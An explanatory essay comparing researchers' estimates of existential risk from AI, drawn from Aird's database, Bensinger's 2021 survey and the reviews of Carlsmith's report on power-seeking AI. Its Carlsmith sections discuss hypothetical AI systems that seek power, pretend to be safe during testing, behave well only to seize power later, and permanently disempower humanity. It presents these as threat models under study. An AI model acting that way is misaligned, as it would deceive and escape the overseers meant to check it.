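# How far AI safety researchers differ on p(doom): Bensinger's survey, Carlsmith's reviewers and Aird's database

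## Aird's database and what an estimate of existential risk measures

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the chance that it leads to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave about 10% in his book *The Precipice*. James Fodor, reviewing the book that year, gave 0.05%, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50%. All three estimates are in a spreadsheet that Aird (2020) compiled, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

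Such an estimate is commonly called p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent dictatorship would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it. The probability is subjective because it expresses how strongly a person believes this will happen. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to base the estimate on.

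Anyone without a settled view soon has to decide whether to defer to other people, which means moving their own probability towards other people's because those people hold it, apart from their arguments. This is hard when the estimates differ a thousandfold, and harder if the people giving them were answering different questions.

Three public collections show how widely p(doom) estimates vary. Michael Aird's database dates from April 2020. Rob Bensinger surveyed 44 researchers in May 2021, and that December the grantmaker Open Philanthropy began posting reviews it had solicited of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Aird's collection is the most mixed, so it best shows how much of a disagreement can come from wording.

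### What the percentages are about

Two people can agree on everything about AI and still give different estimates if one means extinction and the other means any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The estimate for lost potential must be at least as large, since extinction is one way of losing it.

Some entries are not probabilities of a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, appears in the database with "~10%". The number comes from an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, in which he said that failure to align AI (make it try to do what people want) makes the future 10% worse in expectation. An expected loss is a probability multiplied by the share of value lost, so 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything or a one-in-five chance of losing half. Christiano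 later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost.

Deadlines vary too. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, a much-cited conference survey to 2100, Ord's to 2120, and Christiano's has no end date. Ord's own arithmetic shows how much this can matter. He multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity fails to come through that transition in charge of its future. Drop the deadline, suppose that such a system arrives sooner or later, and the same reasoning gives up to 20%. Ord's number would have doubled without his thinking AI any more dangerous. (This assumes that his 20% also holds for a later transition, which Aird's notes leave open.)

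The estimates also differ in which causes they cover. Ord's entry covers "unaligned AI", while Ben Garfinkel's, a later addition, covers AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century by any route. Christiano told AI Impacts that his 10% covered only the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI "wasn't even trying" to do so, which left out most of what people normally worry about.

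Estimates differ in what the estimator assumed people would do about the danger, and this is the difference readers most easily miss. Ord put total existential risk by 2120, from all causes, at one in six, which assumes that humanity will start to take the risks more seriously. If people carry on as they are, he said, the figure is about one in three. (A later copy of the entries, *xrisk questions*, has the full passage.) Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also roughly doubled his AI figure, from 5% to 10%, for a world without additional work by people focused on the long-run future. Yet *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of how researchers put numbers on such risks, generally reads estimates as "business as usual" forecasts. Reading Ord's one in six that way would understate his business-as-usual estimate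 by about half.

### Why Aird collected them

Aird built the database in connection with his work at Convergence Analysis, a research group, and announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), wrote that most of his readers had probably seen estimates of extinction risk from one particular source, and that he believed those estimates had contributed to his own change of career.

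The source was a survey that asked participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008 for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and told readers to take it with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers but noted that some might have meant zero, and counting those as zero would lower the medians.

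Their report does not give the number of respondents, but Aird found in an appendix by Beard and colleagues that there were 13. The median of 13 answers is the seventh in order of size, so the often-repeated 5% may be one person's guess.

Aird expected people to use Ord's new figures in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years, and he saw two dangers in this. One is anchoring, in which a number people have heard influences their later judgements. The other is an information cascade, in which people adopt a figure partly because others hold it, and newcomers then mistake its growing popularity for growing evidence.

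So the post opens with a blank spreadsheet where readers can write down their own estimates before seeing those in the database. For readers already influenced by a number, Aird hoped that a wide range of estimates would provide "anchors in many directions" that would partly cancel out. That works if the errors in the estimates are in different directions. Aird's warning that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked at length gives reason to doubt that they are.

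### How an entry works, and what it loses

Each row lists the estimator, the year, the event (often in the estimator's own words), the estimate as a percentage, the source and Aird's notes. Aird also marked whether he had properly read the source. Conditional estimates, such as Shah's roughly 70% for catastrophe if AI progress takes a sudden jump, are on a separate sheet.

When a reader pointed Aird to the physicist Frank Tipler's remark that humans "will be wiped out this century", Aird entered the quotation but left the estimate blank. He reasoned that people who say something will happen do not always mean that it is more than 50% likely.

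Aird lists many reasons to distrust the estimates. Nobody has directly relevant data, many figures are quick guesses, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead. The estimators are also mostly people who are especially worried about existential risk. This arguably selects for pessimism, because people who dismiss the topic are unlikely to publish a careful estimate of 0.01%. It is unclear how much this inflates the figures, since the estimators may have become worried by studying the risk rather than studied it because they were already worried.

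In 2021 Aird added hedge drift to the list, meaning the loss of caveats as people repeat a claim. He thought the database itself might encourage this, because it draws attention to numbers and away from context. He was right to worry, because *xrisk questions*, which converts the entries into a machine-readable form, misstates some of them. Christiano had told AI Impacts "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and Aird kept that remark in the notes, but *xrisk questions* lists the estimate as a probability of 0.01. It lists Garfinkel's range of 0.1% to 1% as 5.5%, and the investor Jaan Tallinn's range of 33% to 50% as 41.5, which as a probability is 4,150%.

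Better bookkeeping would fix those slips, but estimates of AI risk would still depend on subjective opinion. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, across 13 kinds of hazard, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Researchers can extrapolate from a historical record for asteroids and volcanoes, but for AI they mostly ask people. Beard and colleagues rated individual opinion low to medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty. Surveys that simply combine opinions did a little better, with medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty.

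Beard and colleagues also pointed out that multiplying median answers can give a different result from taking the median of each person's total. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it then kills everyone at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying each person's two answers gives totals of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the two median answers instead gives 25%. Beard and colleagues wanted more structured methods for AI, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts see anonymous summaries of each other's answers and reasons and then revise their own. Nobody had yet used that technique to put numbers on existential risk.

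### The AI entries side by side

The table lists the AI estimates in the main sheet as of May 2020. The last column shows which ones answer roughly the same question as Ord's estimate.

| Estimator | Year | Event | Deadline | Figure | Comparable with Ord's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | ~10% | – |
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 0.05% | Yes, though for one pathway |
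| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Civilisation collapses for good, or all human life ends, because of AI | 100 years | 0–10% | Nearly |
| Conference survey (median) | 2008 | Human extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | 5% | No, extinction only |
| Survey of AI experts | 2017 | "Extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% | No |
| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI optimising against humans | None | ~5% | No |
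| Christiano | 2019 | Loss of the future's expected value through failure to align AI | None | ~10% | No, not a probability |
| Shlegeris | 2020 | AI-induced existential catastrophe | None | 50% | No |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity not surviving AI | None | 33–50% | No, event unclear |

Only three rows survive the comparison, or four with Garfinkel's 0.1% to 1%. (Aird ran into the same trouble in 2021, when he set Bensinger's results against about 15 earlier estimates in a comment on *existential risk from ai survey results* and had to qualify several of them.)

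Comparing estimates for the same event over the same period narrows the gap between the higher estimates but hardly changes the gap at the low end. Shlegeris's 50% is five times Ord's published figure, but only two and a half times the 20% that Ord's reasoning gives without a deadline. Fodor, replying directly to Ord about nearly the same event over the same century, gave an estimate 200 times lower. Part of that gap may arise because Fodor considered only one pathway, but most of it looks like disagreement. He offered his estimates largely to show how far he differed from Ord, and said nobody should take them very seriously. Shah, commenting on the review, criticised some of the inputs and supplied substantially higher ones.

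### Independent impressions

Estimates can also differ in whether they take account of other people's views, and no column shows this difference. *Independent impressions*, which Aird also wrote as MichaelA (2021), distinguishes two things a person might report. An independent impression is what they would believe based on the arguments alone. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what other people believe.

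In Aird's own example, his independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might plausibly be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so his all-things-considered view was closer to theirs, and he based his decisions on that view. He still thought it useful to report his independent impression, labelled as such, to prevent information cascades.

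Without the label, someone who averages published estimates can give one person's reasoning too much weight. For example, Ann's arguments lead her to 5%, and she publishes that figure. Ben's arguments lead him to 25%, but he publishes 15% because he respects Ann's judgment. A newcomer who averages the two published figures gets 10%, which gives Ann's reasoning three times as much weight as Ben's.

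The database mixes estimates that take other people's views into account with estimates that don't. Shah described his 5% as his opinion before updating on other people's views. Ord defended the 50% in his calculation partly by saying that it matched what AI experts and the public say in surveys. Averaging the two men's totals would indirectly count some of those survey respondents' opinions.

It is less clear whether people can keep the two beliefs apart. Emrik, a commenter on Aird's post, thought this hard to do for long because each belief influences the other. If so, the blank spreadsheet is most useful to someone who has not yet read the table above.

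### How entries age

Aird meant the database to be a "living document", but it was last updated on 1 May 2023, according to its front sheet. He also writes there that he now sees various ways to improve it, and offers to link to a better version if somebody else makes one. The latest version of AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table based on the database, is from December 2023.

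Several people in Aird's database have given different estimates at different times. Armstrong went from 33–50% in 2014 to 5–30% in 2020, and Aird noted that either Armstrong had become more optimistic or at least one of the figures never reflected a stable belief. Carlsmith went from 5% to above 10%. Shlegeris went from 50% in 2020 to 25% in 2023, but the later number was for an "AI coup", so even one person's estimates may not be comparable.

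The AI Impacts table still listed Christiano's 2019 figure as his most recent, although he had told AXRP in December 2021 that the loss might be 10% or 20%. In November 2026, he told the audience at his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

A few days later, Patel asked Christiano for a number in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down. A day later, the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, left out the comparison with 1%, an example of hedge drift. Christiano put the risk over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes'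 *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

Christiano's 10% and 50% figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a change in one estimate. The 50% is the probability of losing control to AI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his description of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals control what happens on Earth and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. The 10%, from 2019, was the share of the future's value he expected to be lost to one kind of failure, with no deadline. A 50% chance of a takeover that reduced the future's value by a fifth would also make the future 10% worse in expectation.

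Still, he has become more worried. In 2019 he thought that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", and he now calls a takeover a terrible situation in which many people would be reasonably likely to die. The larger change is in timing. He told Patel that on the current trajectory there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, whereas Ord in 2020 gave 50% for the whole century. Christiano had already told AI Impacts that his figure would be more than 10% "conditioned on AI soon", but the database omits that remark.

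## Bensinger's 2021 survey of researchers

Aird had to compare estimates that people had made at different times and in their own words. A survey avoids that problem by asking everyone the same questions. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Forty-four replied, and their answers still ranged from 2% to 98%.

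### The two questions

Bensinger asked two questions about the probability that the future will be drastically worse overall than it could have been. In the first, the "neglect question", the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, meaning research into how to get reliably good long-term outcomes from highly capable AI. In the second, the "misalignment question", the cause was AI systems not doing, or not optimising, what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

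The neglect question covers only the risk that a huge research effort would remove. In a note, Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made such an effort. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as brain emulations, who work on the problem for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI. Someone who expects companies to ignore good safety research could therefore give a low answer and still be very worried. One respondent gave 20% on neglect and 90% on misalignment, explaining that technical research was necessary but that humanity also needed a major effort on much else.

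Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 gave a higher figure for misalignment, nine gave the same figure for both questions, and five gave a lower figure for misalignment. One of those five (73% and 70%) reasoned that technical research could also prevent AI catastrophes unrelated to misalignment.

The misalignment question is closer to p(doom), though it leaves out cases such as a dictator using an AI that obeys perfectly. Neither question had a deadline, and Bensinger did not say how large a loss counts as drastic. He would have counted a permanent loss of 10% of humanity's potential, whereas Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only when very little of that potential remains. Bensinger thought the lack of a threshold rarely mattered, since many of the feared outcomes would destroy nearly everything, but he later said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

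### Who replied and what they answered

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) passed it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. The survey was open from 3 to 26 May.

The response rate of about 38% is rough, because nobody knows exactly how many people were eligible. The OpenAI contact posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members were eligible. CHAI's contact gave a number from memory. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, and 17 named no employer.

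The mean answer was about 30% for neglect (median 20%) and about 40% for misalignment (median 30%). Bensinger published the anonymised answers in a spreadsheet. The 43 answers on neglect given as a single number range from 1.9% to 98%, with the middle half between 10% and 50%. Those on misalignment range from 2% to 98%, with the middle half between 15% and 63%. Four people put misalignment below 10%, and five put it at 90% or more.

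### Does employer explain the spread?

Partly, and almost entirely because of MIRI. These are the answers to the misalignment question, grouped by the employer people named.

| Employer | Answers | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 43% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 15% | 10–56% |
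| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 26% | 2–30% |
| None named | 16 | 45% | 35% | 3–95% |
| Everyone | 43 | 40% | 30% | 2–98% |

All five people who named MIRI as their employer gave higher figures than any of the 22 who named another employer. Differences between the employers' averages account for about 61% of the variance in these 27 people's answers, but 11% when MIRI is excluded. Sorting the other 22 people at random into groups of the same sizes would give 14% on average, so there is no sign that employer mattered outside MIRI. The groups are tiny, though, and a real difference between, say, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy could easily go unnoticed.

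The respondents who named no employer are a bigger problem. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI and only five respondents named it, so some of those who named no employer may also work there. Ten answers were above 63%, five from people who named MIRI and five from people who named no employer. If all ten came from MIRI, employer would account for every answer above 63%, but the other 33 answers would still range from 2% to 63%, a factor of about thirty.

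The kind of work respondents did explains less of the variation in their answers. The 26 who ticked only technical safety research had a median answer of 35%, and the ten who ticked only governance or strategy had a median of about 17%. But answers ranged from 2% to 98% in the first group and from 6% to 95% in the second.

### Wording and mood

Several respondents commented that their figure depended on how they had read the question. A strategy researcher at FHI gave 50% for misalignment but noted that the question, read broadly, might include futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. On the most plausible narrow reading, the researcher's answer was more like 15%. Another FHI respondent gave 56%, taking the question to be about AI doing things that are bad for the future. That respondent's answer was 38% if the question was read literally, as concerning only the deployers'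 intentions, which might themselves be bad. A MIRI respondent gave 96%, but would have said 85% if deployers who didn't care what happened did not count as having intended something better.

These shifts are large for the individuals, but using all three alternative figures leaves the median at 30% and the range at 2% to 98%. This is only a partial test, because other respondents may have read the question in unusual ways without mentioning it.

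Some of the figures were also unstable. A CHAI researcher who answered to the nearest three percentage points said that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answer by tens of points. Another respondent spent about three minutes on the question. The only respondent who refused to give single figures gave ranges of 10–50% for neglect and 10–90% for misalignment, and felt that something "pathological" happened when trying to answer. This person was much happier saying that the problem was among the most important in the world and a group should treat it as its top priority.

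Instability of this kind could explain much of the difference between an answer of 20% and one of 50%, but it is a poor explanation for the extremes. The OpenAI researcher who gave 2% put the chance that humans build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) at about 94%. Nearly all of the disagreement between that person and the MIRI researchers who answered in the high nineties must therefore be about what happens after AGI is built.

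### Bensinger's own prediction

The survey grew out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bensinger had criticised an analysis that gave some AI risks a low probability. He had quoted his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to the neglect question.

He was wrong. Among respondents who named one of those employers and did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) gave more than 10%. Among the technical researchers, 10 of 15 did. Bensinger thought the field had probably shifted since 2017, but he also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim.

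Much of the error in Bensinger's prediction comes from people's preference for round numbers. Five of the eight who fell short had answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted "10% or more", he would have been right, because 16 of the 19 answers met that threshold. When quoting the share of researchers above a threshold, it helps to check how many gave exactly that number.

### Why an earlier survey came out lower

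Six forum users recorded guesses at the median answer on neglect before seeing the results, and five guessed too low. Aird, who had guessed 6%, compared the results with the estimates in his database and found that they ranked about fourth highest of about 15. This surprised him, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the organisations surveyed.

The most awkward comparison was with a survey Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020. They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time was 23%, and the median was 10%. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

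The 2020 question was broader than either of Bensinger's because it included deliberate misuse and wars that AI had made worse. The median respondent in 2020 thought that if a catastrophe happened, there was only a 50% chance that it would be one of the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. An estimate for misalignment alone should therefore have been lower, but Bensinger's median for it was three times the 2020 median for the broader question.

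Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 17-point gap between the two means. The answers on misalignment have a standard deviation of 29 points, so with 43 answers, the standard error of their mean is about 4.5 points.

MIRI's share of the replies helps explain the means but explains little about the medians. Of the people who named an employer, 19% named MIRI in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the earlier one. Without the five MIRI answers, the mean for misalignment falls from 40% to 35%, but the median doesn't change. Even if all ten answers above 63% came from MIRI, the other 33 would have a median of 22%.

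The two surveys also went to different people. Clarke and his colleagues did not contact OpenAI or DeepMind, and they included many smaller groups, some not mainly focused on advanced AI. Inviting OpenAI can't have raised Bensinger's average, since its staff gave the lowest figures, but the smaller groups may well have lowered the 2020 average. At FHI, which was in both surveys and supplied the most labelled answers in Bensinger's, the median was 15%, not far from the 2020 figure.

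Bensinger pointed to the answer format as a possible explanation. His respondents filled in a blank, whereas the 2020 respondents chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Such a list plausibly makes low answers seem normal, and this would be easy to test by giving each format to a random half of one group.

Bias toward higher estimates is also possible. Many respondents would have known that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had probably followed the forum argument, so they may have anchored on his views or wanted to please him.

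Several people also suspected that researchers keep high estimates to themselves because publishing them would make them sound like cranks rather than careful scientists. One forum user had noticed giving lower figures than usual to people whom high ones might put off. But Aird pointed out that this would explain only why Bensinger's anonymous answers were higher than the signed estimates in the database, not the gap with the 2020 survey, which was also anonymous. Aird came to think that several small effects had probably combined, and nobody in the discussion found a better explanation. The surveys differed in their questions, invitations and format, so the data can't separate these causes.

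### Where opinion stands now

Safety researchers remain far more worried than AI researchers in general. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Who responds can change such results greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a slightly altered version of the question, asked before the event began. The median was in the 40–60% band.

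*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs but did not ask for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came through a single fellowship. Safety researchers who reject the statement could also differ widely on p(doom), since someone at 10% and someone at 90% can both think the world underrates the danger.

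The most recent figures come from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

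That spread is a little narrower than Bensinger's, but the question and the people were different. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of views and guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so disagreement about timing accounts for only about 6% of the variance in their estimates. The wording still caused problems. One attendee put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

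## Carlsmith's report and its reviewers

Bensinger's survey shows how far apart researchers were, but a single percentage can't show where two people's reasoning differs. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made those differences easier to see by splitting one route to catastrophe into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. Twelve reviewers then published their own probabilities for the argument, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%.

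The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what power over people would do for them. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These are his premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and his probabilities from April 2021:

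1. *Timelines*: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. *Incentives*: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty*: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. *High-impact failures*: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
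5. *Disempowerment*: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. *Catastrophe*: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability most. For the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless they were good at pretending to be safe. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far less severe than humanity losing control of its future.

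Carlsmith told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He considered the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, because AI could seize power even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. The version with that note came out as a preprint in June 2022.

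### Who the reviewers were

Carlsmith posted the first ten public reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021. He added Eli Lifland's in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but did not agree to its publication.

The twelve reviewers are too few, and their backgrounds too varied, for the spread of their estimates to show much about how common each view is among AI safety specialists. Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and the other was an academic computer scientist. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". Nate Soares of MIRI, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, Garfinkel and Lifland were much closer to the field.

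| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
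| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous academic | Unclear | 50% | – | >80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

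(Soares based his total on a three-premise version of the argument. His six figures here were a quick check and multiply to 69%. The anonymous academic may have misread the last premise.)

Reviewers with similar totals can hold very different views. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2%, but Wallace's figure was low mainly because Wallace doubted that anyone will build APS systems by 2070. With Carlsmith's 65% for timelines, Wallace's total would be about 11%, twice Carlsmith's own. The engineer was confident about timelines but expected early accidents and the reactions to them to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. With Carlsmith's figure for that premise, the engineer's total would be about 15%.

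Garfinkel disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about how difficult alignment is. His *Alignment report reviewer questions* compares a plane that rarely crashes, which takes a lot of engineering, with trousers that rarely explode, which take none because no sensible way of making trousers leads to explosions. He thought it an open question where an AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone falls between these two. He argued that a personal assistant trained with human feedback would have to pass through many visibly bad stages before it became a competent world-conqueror, and that people would have to keep rewarding it. Carlsmith replied that he worried more about people rewarding good behaviour from a system that behaves well only to gain power later, but he conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story".

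Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith argued about whether misaligned AI systems would be corrected. Aschenbrenner compared such systems to China and Amazon, powerful agents whose aims differ from other people's but which competition and institutions keep in check. He argued that a rogue system would face rival AIs, cyber defences and governments able to bomb its data centres. Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful doesn't protect the weak. Humans constantly check each other and no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. The analogy shows that rivalry among AI systems isn't enough for safety, but it doesn't settle how long people with good tools could keep up, which was the real disagreement between the two.

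### Lifland and Thorstad, premise by premise

Lifland's 30% is about 1.4 million times Thorstad's total. Each total is the product of the reviewer's probabilities for the premises, so the ratio between the totals equals the product of the ratios for each premise.

| Premise | Lifland | Thorstad | Lifland ÷ Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
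| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 0.5% | 160 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for a factor of 120,000 in the gap between Lifland's and Thorstad's estimates, and the other four premises for a factor of about 11. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Lifland that people will be able to build APS systems, and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 40% for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, Thorstad's total would have been 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

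Lifland's high figures come partly from the number of people who might build such systems. Even if one careful company succeeds, a less careful one can still deploy something dangerous. If twenty developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance of at least one doing so would be 88%. Lifland thought Carlsmith's wording led readers to picture one system or a few, and so to underrate this risk.

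Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that many kinds of agent will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He was also sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently. He still holds the first objection, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets it out in full. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help with many of its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument requires the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

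Thorstad thinks ordinary misalignment doesn't establish that. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. But he notes that many of these examples involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand instructions much better. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

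This is a real objection to arguments that treat any misalignment as deadly. The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, though, because a system that planned to seize power later would give the same answer, and Thorstad grants that such a system would have reason to deceive people. His case also doesn't support an estimate as low as 0.1%, because showing that a claim is unproved doesn't show that it is almost certainly false.

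### The dispute over multiplying premises

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total, partly out of deference to pessimists. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. Both suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a cautious probability and ends up with a total that is too low.

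Soares pressed this objection hardest. He argued that people who want to sound reasonable avoid probabilities near 100%. If they assign about 50% to every step, the product is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares feared that it came mostly from dividing the argument into steps. His cautionary example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's first campaign for the Republican nomination might fail.

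People can also forget to update on the earlier premises when they estimate a later one. By the fifth premise, the reader should be assuming that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Soares thought that very few systems could do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone, so the fifth premise should be close to certain by then. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a higher figure. Doubling his 40% estimate for this premise would have raised his total to about 10%.

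Carlsmith had anticipated the general problem. In an appendix, he reduced the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because he already knew his original six estimates and admitted that they shaped his thinking. He also reversed the argument to estimate the chance that things go well, and got about 95%.

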